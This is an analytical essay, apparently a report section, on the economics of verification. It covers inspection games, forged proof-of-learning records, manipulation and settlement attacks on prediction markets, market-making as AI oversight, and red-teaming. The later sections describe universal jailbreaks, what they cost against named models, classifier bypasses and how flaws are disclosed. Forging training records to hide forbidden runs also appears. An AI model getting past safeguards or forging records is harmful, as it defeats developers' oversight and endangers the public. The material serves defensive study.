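The promise has to be credible, because an inspector who expects honesty would rather save the cost of inspecting. von Stengel describes using a public randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide when to inspect. In that model the inspector also has a fixed number of inspections, and the other side behaves only until the inspections run out. A party who knows the limit is ten visits a year can cheat freely from the tenth visit until the next year. A constant rate of random checks avoids this.

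The party that commits to a checking rate should be one that loses when false claims succeed. Suppose instead that an inspector earns 10 for each lie it finds and loses nothing when it misses one. If it commits to checking 10% of claims, nobody lies, so it finds nothing and loses 0.1 per claim. If it commits to 9.9%, lying becomes worthwhile and every claim is false, so it earns about 0.9 per claim. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, likewise finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase offences when the inspector moves first.

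Random checks save little when a single lie is worth far more than the penalty. Landis makes this point about rollups. With $10 billion to steal and a deposit of $9.8 million, the check rate would have to be 99.9% to deter theft.

### Forged training records

The same choices arise when a client pays a provider to train or run an AI model. The client can repeat the whole computation, repeat a random part of it or ask for a proof. Repeating part of a training run requires a record of its intermediate steps. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a standard form for this record, called proof-of-learning.

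The provider saves checkpoints, copies of the model at successive stages of training, along with the data it used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy. As *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains, the two only have to match within a set distance. The scheme relied on the assumption that forging a record that passed this test would be at least as hard as training the model.

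That would have kept the cost ratio at or below 1, but other researchers found a counterexample to the assumption. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) then showed, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, that forgery could take a fraction of the resources that even the earlier attacks had required. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises models. A forged record can also hide which data a developer used by showing a different route to the same final model.

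Later papers disagree about what a secure record should achieve. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) keeps the original aim and considers only forgers who want to use fewer resources than honest training would require. It argues that anyone willing to use more might as well train the model.

This is reasonable for someone who wants to claim a stolen model, but not for a developer who wants to hide a forbidden training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring forgery to fail even if the developer spends, say, twice what the original training cost. The developer also knows the true record, which may make it easier to construct a false one.

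*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead requires only that cheating should not be profitable. According to Zhao and colleagues, this weaker standard greatly reduces the computation needed for verification, but the verifier still has to repeat at least a fixed number of passes through the training data. The paper also notes that verifiers may skip this work, and finds that rewarding them only for catching cheats does not work.

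### The price of a proof and of a sample

A proof that covers every step would make penalties and random checks unnecessary, but Zhao and colleagues noted in 2024 that such proofs need so much computation that their use is limited for large tasks like machine learning. More recent proofs still need a lot of computation. In the 2026 digit experiment by Guan and colleagues, the honest prover took about 60 times as long as the computation. The proofs studied by Anchuri and colleagues show only that someone knows the record of a computation, and they take 2.9 machine-hours for every hour of Arbitrum's activity.

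Verde, the 2025 system for checking training jobs, uses at least one extra full run instead of proofs. Repeating a random sample of jobs costs even less. The table compares the extra cost of each method for a job that takes $100 of computing. The figures for random samples use the committed rate from the inspection game.

| Method | Average extra cost | What it relies on |
|---|---:|---|
| Proof at 60 times the cost | about $6,000 | The proof system |
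| Second full run | $100 | One honest provider |
| Repeating 10% of jobs | $10 | A penalty of 9 times the gain from cheating |
| Repeating 1% of jobs | $1 | A penalty of 99 times the gain |

The figure of 60 comes from a small image classifier and a non-cryptographic method, so a proof for a large language model could take much more or less computation. Even if the figure is considerably off, a proof would still take more computation than the 10% sample, because to match it, the proof would have to take only a tenth as much as the computation being checked.

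A proof covers every job, while a 10% sample misses nine out of ten false results if the provider cheats anyway. Sampling works well against a provider who saves $50 a job by secretly running a smaller model, since a $450 penalty removes the expected profit. If one false result is worth $1 million to the provider, the penalty has to be $9 million, and the client must be able to collect it.

How well sampling works also depends on the test applied to each job. If a forged training record passes when the verifier repeats the computation, sampling more parts of it won't expose the forgery. Verde helps by fixing the order of operations, so the verifier can require an exact match instead of accepting results that are close.

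## Prediction markets: the capital needed to correct a false price

A prediction market rewards people for correcting errors without anyone having to hire an inspector. If the price is wrong, a trader who knows better can expect to profit by betting against it, and whoever pushed it there can expect a loss. But the honest trader must first find out that the price is wrong, then have enough money to move it and leave that money in the market until the question is settled.

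Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes an independent safety inspection next year, and nothing if it fails. The evidence supports a 20% chance of passing, so the contract should cost about $0.20. The developer wants customers to see 80%, so it starts buying contracts to raise the price.

### What it costs to move a price

Many prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase. A common design is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, set out in general form. For a yes-or-no question, the program keeps track of the number of "yes" shares sold, y, and "no" shares sold, n, and computes

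C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trade costs the difference between C before and after it. The price of a yes share is e^(y/b) divided by the sum of the two exponentials, so the yes and no prices always add up to $1. The number b sets the market's liquidity, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the price. It follows from these formulas that raising the yes price from p to p′ costs

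b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

With b = 100, the developer pays 100 × ln(0.8/0.2), or $139, to raise the price from 20% to 80%, and receives 277 yes shares. The honest trader restores the price by buying 277 no shares, which also costs $139. If the true probability is 20%, the no shares are worth $222 on average and the yes shares $55, so the honest trader expects to gain $83 and the developer expects to lose the same amount.

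The two sides need equal capital here only because 20% and 80% are equally far from 50%. Raising the price from 20% to 25% costs the developer $6.45, but reversing that change costs $22.31, about 3.5 times as much, because "no" shares cost more than "yes" shares at those prices. The honest side has the advantage when someone tries to hide a small risk. If a contract on a serious accident should trade at 5%, pushing it down to 1% costs $161, and restoring it costs only $4.

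The market maker can also lose up to b ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, or $69 when b = 100. The operator has to cover this loss as a subsidy.

### Why nobody may correct the price

An honest trader with only $50 can bring the price down from 80% to about 49%. If someone else finishes the correction, the developer can buy again, and each time the developer spends another $139, honest traders must spend another $139 to reverse it. They expect to profit from every round, but they receive the profit only at settlement. Until then, they need as much capital as the developer is willing to spend.

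Tying up capital costs traders the return they could earn elsewhere, which matters most when the price error is small. If the price is 25% when the true probability is 20%, a "no" share costs $0.75 and is worth $0.80 on average. If the market settles in a year and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, buying "no" shares is worthwhile only until they cost about $0.76. The "yes" price then falls to about 24% and stays there. If settlement is two years away, even the first "no" share returns less than 5% a year on average.

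The bet is also risky. In the larger example, the system passes the inspection one time in five, and the honest trader then loses the whole $139. Economists often model cautious traders as maximising the average logarithm of their wealth. Such a trader with $200 would stop betting when the price fell to 38%, and one with $1,000 would stop at 24%.

The trader must also find out that 80% is wrong. If this takes $100 of research, the expected gain of $83 doesn't cover it. Most prices may be roughly right, and if only one in ten is as wrong as this one, a trader who investigates them all earns about $8 per investigation before research costs. This is the verifier's dilemma again. The second trader to finish the research may find the price already corrected and earn nothing.

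The developer may accept losing $83 if the false price helps it win a $10,000 customer. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes politicians who bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger. In a 2009 model, Hanson and Oprea found that a manipulator could make prices more accurate, because the manipulator's losses attract informed traders. But those traders need capital, and they have to recognise the manipulation. Someone who thinks the developer is buying because of good private test results will hesitate to bet against it.

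### How long false prices last

Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform whose currency users could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. Their bets contained no information about the questions, so an efficient market should have completely reversed the price changes.

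The bets initially created a gap of 10 points between the average prices in the raised and lowered groups. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had therefore reversed 25% of the manipulation after a week and 44% after two months. Among markets still open then, they had reversed 41%.

| Markets | Share reversed after one week |
|---|---:|
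| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders | 37% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

Metaculus is a separate forecasting site, so its forecasts gave traders an easy way to notice that a Manifold price was wrong. The difference fits the idea that the effort needed to become informed matters, but fewer than one in ten of the questions were on both sites and the result was only weakly significant.

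These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the team excluded any that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move by 5 points. A trader could therefore earn very little by correcting a price. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, the bets averaged about $16 and moved prices by 4 points. Among markets with recent trading, other traders reversed 43% of the change, compared with 51% in similar markets in the first experiment. The second sample was too small to show whether real money made a difference.

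Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price shift of the same size to last longer in very large markets, because reversing it would be more expensive for cautious traders with limited budgets. But traders also earn more by correcting a large market, so the effect could go the other way, and the experiment can't show which is right. Its results apply most directly to an organisation that opens hundreds of small markets on how its AI systems will behave, where a cheap bet could distort a forecast for months.

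Traders may also treat the false price as evidence. In the team's simulations, 11 cautious traders with fixed beliefs reversed about 40% of a push to the price. When they adopted the market price as their own belief, they reversed none of it. Earlier research was more reassuring. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled large bets at racetracks, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But races end quickly, and gamblers may broadly agree on each horse's chances, so the result may not apply to other markets.

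### A trader with much of the money

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a much richer trader who always valued the contract 10 points above its expected true value. The whale needed about 40% of the market's money to cause a meaningful error.

The mathematical version of the model is more useful than this threshold. Once the price settles, its error equals the whale's share of the capital times the error in the whale's belief. A whale with 40% of the money and a 10-point bias shifts the price by 4 points. If the whale acts as though the contract is worth 80% when the true probability is 20%, the same share shifts the price by 24 points, to 44%.

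According to the formula, the error in the second case stays under 5 points only if the whale has at most a twelfth of the capital, so honest traders need at least 11 times as much money as the whale. In the earlier example with the market maker, they needed only as much as the manipulator. The simulated traders need more because they are cautious and bet less as the price approaches what they believe, so removing the last few points of error takes a great deal of capital.

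Informed traders earned more when the whale was present, as expected from the argument about manipulators' losses. However, these traders received free new information at every step, and the whale had no goals outside the market. Smart and colleagues also tested traders who copy the market price. Mild copying made little difference, but when traders relied entirely on the price, errors lasted longer and the price could swing back and forth.

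### Settlement by vote

A correct price does not help an honest trader if the market then declares the wrong outcome. In March 2025, Polymarket, a large prediction market, had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the market settled as "yes" although no qualifying agreement had been reached. Traders had exchanged about $7 million on the question.

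Polymarket uses a system called UMA to settle some questions. Someone proposes an outcome and typically deposits a $750 bond, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it with a bond of the same size. Holders of UMA's digital token then vote, with more weight for those who have staked more tokens. Whatever outcome wins the vote counts as correct. An honest voter has to read the rules and find the evidence, while a careless one can vote for whatever the majority seems likely to choose.

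Liu and colleagues calculate how much stake a vote needs if voters can lose their stake for supporting a false outcome. An attacker needs 65% of the votes, so the total stake must be at least the possible gain divided by 0.65. If an attacker could gain $1.3 million, voters need to stake $2 million in total, so that the attacker would have to risk $1.3 million to control the result. They applied this rule to 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, using the money bet on each outcome as the possible gain. For 24 of them, the required stake exceeded the total held by UMA's voters.

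Enough voters also have to take part. In the proposed system, each vote has a fixed pool of rewards, which voters share in proportion to their stake. In the team's simulations, when an AI-assisted check cost each voter an average of $0.20, a pool of about $20 was enough for 99% of the questions with enough available stake. The pool needed rose to about $120 when checking cost $1, for about five minutes of human work, and to about $480 when it cost $4, for about twenty minutes. These amounts are low because a few voters with large stakes can often secure a question by themselves.

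Checking whether an AI system is safe could take far longer than twenty minutes. A forty-hour audit at $100 an hour would cost $4,000, or 1,000 times the highest average cost in the simulation. If every voter's costs rose by the same factor, the corresponding pool would be about $480,000.

The estimates also leave out careless voters, because Liu and colleagues assume that everyone who votes has paid for the check and knows the right answer. The threat of losing stake gives large voters a reason to pay for it. Someone with $100,000 at stake who skips a $4 check and is wrong one time in 1,000 loses $100 per vote on average. The threat works only if somebody appeals every false result and a trusted reviewer then decides correctly. The security proof assumes both. The reviewer can take the guilty voters' stake and compensate users, but the original settlement stands.

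The method bases the possible gain on money inside the market, so an attacker who wants a false verdict for other reasons may be willing to lose the stake. If a question is worded ambiguously, the reviewer may also have no single correct answer to enforce, as in a Polymarket dispute over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy's outfit counted as a suit.

### Changing the outcome itself

Some contracts settle automatically on a published figure instead of a vote, but traders still have an incentive to cheat. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher after five minutes. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin just before the deadline to push the price above or below its starting level.

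After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each round. In rounds that were nearly even just before the close, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted longer.

The team classified the 10% of rounds with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When the late trading in these rounds went against a side that the market had rated at 90% or higher, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal rounds. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 matched the team's profile of a manipulator. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds over two months and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

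The honest traders could have estimated the odds correctly and still lost, because the manipulators changed the result after those bets were made. More capital in the prediction market would not have protected them. To defend their position, they would have had to trade against the manipulators in the much larger Bitcoin market during the last few seconds.

Changing the rules was more effective. From 14 August 2026, Polymarket settled the contract on the average Bitcoin price over the final 60 seconds, so a push lasting ten seconds had a sixth of its previous effect. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that fitted the profile made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000.

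The profit comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Dai and colleagues identified manipulators by their profits, so some may have been lucky and would have earned less later under any rules. But the unusual Bitcoin trading also largely disappeared, and the remaining late pushes against the favoured side succeeded no more often than in normal rounds. A separate fifteen-minute contract had only a 7% rise in late trading imbalance and no reversal, which suggests that a longer contract also helps.

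### Subsidies, limits and longer windows

A larger subsidy helps most when research is expensive. Suppose the inspection market opens at 50%, and $100 of research would show that the right price is 20%. With b = 100, a trader who moves the price to 20% expects to earn only $19, so nobody does the research. The expected profit covers the cost of the research once b reaches about 519, but the operator then risks losing up to $360.

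The larger b also makes manipulation more expensive. Raising the price from 20% to 80% would now cost the developer about $720 instead of $139. But reversing the change would also cost the honest trader about $720, so a subsidy can make a shortage of capital worse. A subsidy works best when many traders could afford to correct the price and only lack a reason to investigate.

Position limits cap how much one person can bet. PredictIt limited each trader to $3,500 per contract in 2025, whereas Kalshi advertised trades of up to $100 million for eligible institutions in 2024. Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits for election markets where regulators can enforce them. On Polymarket, where traders use pseudonyms, a rich trader could avoid a limit by opening more accounts.

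Limits also restrict honest traders. With b = 100 and a limit of $50 per account, one account can raise the price from 20% to about 51%. Moving the price back costs about $94, so it takes two honest accounts. A limit therefore helps when many people can recognise a false price, but it can protect the manipulator if only one expert has the evidence.

Averaging over a longer window has fewer drawbacks. If a regulator uses the average price over 30 days, raising it from 20% to 80% for one day adds only 2 points to the average. To move the average further, the manipulator has to keep the price high for longer, which gives honest traders time to investigate and raise money. But averaging would have done little against the small pushes on Manifold, because about 70% of their effect remained after 30 days.

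A longer wait before settlement ties up honest traders' money, while a longer averaging window does not. An operator can reduce this cost by paying interest on traders' deposits. Honest voters face the same problem if their stake stays locked while a reviewer considers appeals, and Liu and colleagues leave the best length of that period to future work.

### Using markets to oversee AI

An ordinary prediction market needs an outcome that someone can eventually observe. Many questions about AI have no such outcome, or have one that arrives too late. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed replacing the observed outcome with the opinion a person would reach after hearing all the relevant arguments.

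The method trains two models. The market maker predicts the probability that the person will finally answer yes to a question. The trader then writes an argument meant to change that prediction as much as possible. The market maker makes a new prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops moving. Suppose the prediction for "Is this program safe?" starts at 30%, rises to 80% after the trader cites a set of tests, and falls to 10% after the trader points out that the tests skipped one function. If no further argument moves it, the final prediction is 10%. After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the trader.

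The trader's reward for each argument depends on how far it moves the prediction, so the same model plays both the honest and the dishonest party. Hubinger requires the trader to be myopic, so that it optimizes only its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could release its information in small pieces to collect more rewards. Each argument can also come with a copy of the trader that can be questioned in later steps, similar to cross-examination in debate.

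Hubinger's proposal doesn't model an honest trader's budget, the money they put up, or the effort of searching for an argument. A stable prediction could therefore mean either that the answer is right or that it rests on an obfuscated argument.

The method may also use more of the judge's time than debate. A commenter on the post argued that the market maker can at best predict what a person would think after reading a given number of arguments. In a debate with the same number of turns, the hope is to reach the answer the person would give after examining an exponentially larger tree of arguments.

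*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making with existing language models, using prompts instead of training. The same model acted as market maker and trader for up to ten rounds, stopping early when the last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other. The paper compared the final answers with the market maker's first answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

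Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for the Qwen models. The gains were smaller for the GPT and Llama models, whose average accuracy fell slightly on questions about justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models did worse after market making on four of the five sets. Some of the gains may have come from extra computation, since the final answers used several times as much as the first ones.

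Gho and colleagues assumed that both models acted in good faith. They did not test a trader trained to deceive or model an honest trader's costs. Their experiment therefore shows that exchanging arguments can improve some models' answers, but not that an honest trader could afford to correct a dishonest one. Evidence Markets, the staking system described earlier, also leaves open whether an honest trader could afford to do so.

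Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, come closer to the question by pricing each piece of information. They start from a problem with paying for information according to its immediate effect. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, but a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both earns more by revealing only the first.

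In their market, an AI agent reads the information on offer before deciding what to buy for its principal. It can also buy further information to help it judge the first offer, then more to judge that, up to a fixed depth. The agent forgets any information it doesn't buy. They prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that follows the same rules. The result accounts for what the buyer pays but not for sellers' production costs, and the paper calls the protocol unsuitable when information is expensive to generate.

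For that case, they propose a second mechanism that extends Hubinger's market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of an AI model take turns adding information until none predicts a profit from adding more. The person then uses everything they have learned to judge how much each contribution improved their decision, and rewards it by that amount minus its price.

This mechanism does include an honest party's costs, and those costs can make it fail. In the paper's example, a cheap true claim would lead the buyer to the better of two choices, a gain of 1 over the other choice. A second cheap claim misleadingly refutes the first, and nobody will pay the 100 it costs to answer that refutation. The first model predicts that the refutation would be made and go unanswered, so it never makes the true claim.

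Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this expense the "cost of defense". They hope to prove that the buyer's loss can never exceed some measure of it, but have not yet done so. A subsidy of 100 would get the true claim defended in this example. In practice, whoever paid the subsidy would have to choose which claims to defend before knowing which were true.

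## Red-teaming: one success against complete coverage

A developer who releases an AI model has to build the model's defences before knowing how attackers will try to get past them. An attacker needs only one way to get dangerous help from the model, so the developer has to block every way. Red teams try to find these ways before attackers do.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, smaller programs that block dangerous questions and answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, such as biological weapons, so an attacker can reuse it. Here the developer and the red team are both on the honest side.

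### Finding one weakness and finding them all

Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses, and finding any particular one takes an average of 100 hours of random searching. An attacker finds one of them after about 5 hours. The honest side finds its first one just as fast, but its search slows down as it fixes what it finds. The last weakness alone takes 100 hours, and finding all 20 takes 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 360 hours. The honest side therefore searches about 72 times as long as the attacker, not counting time spent on fixes. With 100 weaknesses, the ratio is about 519.

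The honest side can slow attackers down without fixing every weakness. Finding and fixing 15 of the 20 takes about 131 hours of searching and raises the average time an attacker needs to find one from 5 hours to 20. Fixing 19 takes about 260 hours and raises that average to 100. Each fix also works against every attacker, whereas attackers who don't share their discoveries each have to search for themselves.

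The honest side's position improves further if one fix blocks several related attacks. If the 20 weaknesses form four families of five, and fixing one member closes the whole family, the honest side needs about 42 hours to close them all. The ratio of its hours to the dishonest side's falls from 72 to about 8.

Layers of safeguards instead increase the effort a successful attack takes. If one attempt in 100 gets past each of three safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently, only one attempt in a million gets past all three. The developer builds three safeguards instead of one, and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many attempts. But if the same attempts get past all three, the second and third add nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

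The system card also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges. This is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start, for example because OpenAI closes the account. In that case, an attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of 50 exchanges would complete all of them in only 0.5% of attempts. If the attacker can retry a failed exchange, the total effort is just the sum of the effort for each one.

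### How attack and defence compute trade off

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much compute attackers and defenders used. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. They then calculated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against a spam filter built from a language model.

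Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they studied, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the attacker's compute rose with the square root of the defender's, for example, 100 times as much compute for training would mean attacks needed only ten times as much. But the defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew. The researchers conclude that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this trend continues, though their largest model had only about 12 billion parameters.

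The attacker also has to spend compute on each message, while the defender's adversarial training covers all of them. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training using a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, as much as ten such attacks, cut the success rate to under 10%.

The experiments also tested whether training against one attack protects a model from related attacks. Training against a strong attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack changed slightly, but no model reliably resisted a very different version.

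Without such training, a larger model is not reliably safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured robustness by the compute an attacker needs. It compared models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack.

### Expert hours and market prices

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how hard an attack is by how long experts have to work on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Finding one in the second system took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

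UK AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break. Anyone can download these models and switch off their safeguards, and the developer can't patch the copies.

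Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into their defences.

The figures from 2026 are similar in size. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. But by February 2026 UK AISI had automated the search for universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so expert hours no longer account for all the resources used.

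Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the cost in dollars. They worked with the research nonprofit FAR.AI to test four models in July 2026, using 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-guided combinations. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | In 500 expert-guided trials | Average cost of finding one at random |
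|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the success rate from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini, so a skilled attacker could pay much less than these prices. Anthropic's spending on Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get equally dangerous help from another company's model for $58.

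Open-weight models may take even less effort to break. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave prohibited answers to 44% of 1,849 test requests. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two.

### What safeguards cost to run

A classifier uses compute on every exchange and sometimes refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chatbot. A later version refused 0.38% but added 23% to the compute needed to run the model.

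*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its classifiers stronger while having them use less compute. Anthropic paid red-teamers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and counted a flaw as serious if one jailbreak worked on more than five of the questions. In the older system, testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. In a new classifier that read each answer together with its question, they found two in 226,000 queries, or one in 113,000.

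With so few discoveries, that difference could be due to chance. The discovery times point in the same direction but are also weak evidence. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the older system after an average of 27 hours, and one in the newer system after 100 hours.

The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old one. Anthropic then cut its compute by a factor of 40, mainly by running a very lightweight check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. If the older system's 23% compute overhead is the right starting point, the overhead is now around 1%. The final version flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with 3,800 before. Some of those 500 are dangerous, so wrongful refusals are fewer than that.

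Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to attackers. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tested reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, respectively.

Fewer wrongful refusals can mean more unsafe answers. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its other safeguards, the model wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But it answered 5.7% of the most dangerous biology requests unsafely, up from 4.2%. OpenAI compensates with classifiers and monitoring, and acknowledges that its stricter cyber safeguards create friction for legitimate users.

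### Costs that only honest testers pay

The same search often carries more risk for a tester than for an attacker, though these comparisons treat the two as equal. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not apply. An attacker can ignore the policies and replace a banned account, but a researcher who plans to publish under their own name has to take both the policies and the legal risk seriously.

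Honest testers then have to get someone to act on what they find. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests models for several developers before release, but still finds that developers dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may prefer not to acknowledge a report because it could later be used as evidence of negligence.

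*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from legal action, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. Both would cover researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Because malicious users might claim the same protection, it would depend on whether the person had obeyed the law and a strict disclosure policy. The paper also objects to companies judging good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed.

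*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) offers legal wording that developers can adopt, a standard report form and a design for bounties. It also proposes a centre that would pass each report to every affected company, since one jailbreak may work on several models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten US state bills on frontier AI.

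By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic had dedicated routes for reporting jailbreaks.

| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty | Acceptance into the programme and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty | Acceptance, a confidentiality agreement and consent to publish |
| Anthropic, cyber misuse of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | Agreement on when to publish |
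| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Jailbreaks fall outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks fall outside the disclosure programme |

The confidentiality agreements can stop a tester from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allows such warnings, but does not pay for the work.

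Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and set a deadline for publication. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released a first version of such a system, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. FLARE-AI still depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

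Some evaluators have set their own disclosure rules. Transluce, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, promises developers advance notice of serious flaws but keeps the right to publish. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, requires its users to have a disclosure policy.

### How well the remedies work

Bounties can pay for a lot of searching. Anthropic's first bounty programme for its classifiers had an estimated 183 active participants. The company paid almost $3,000 for survey answers about how long they had worked, so their hours are self-reported and may be too high. The later tests by Cunningham and colleagues took over 1,700 hours.

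The searches found some flaws but missed others. In the bounty tests of one version of the 2026 classifiers, nobody found a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A bounty also leaves the tester with the cost of failure, as in the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a search takes 100 hours and the tester values an hour at $100. If half of all searches succeed and the developer accepts half of the resulting reports, the tester needs a $40,000 bounty to break even. Publishing the grading rules and allowing appeals could lower that figure by making acceptance more predictable.

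Rapid patching has one well-documented field test. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique only got the model to do routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Within about two weeks, the company trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

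The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how many related techniques the patch stops. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and they use this to dispute Google's view that fixes need long-term effort. The transfer results from Howe and colleagues support a narrower claim, that a fix covers closely related jailbreaks but not distantly related ones.

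A newer model can resist jailbreaks better in one subject without improving in others. In expert-guided tests, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

Developers can at least avoid having to discover the same attack twice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes testing the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

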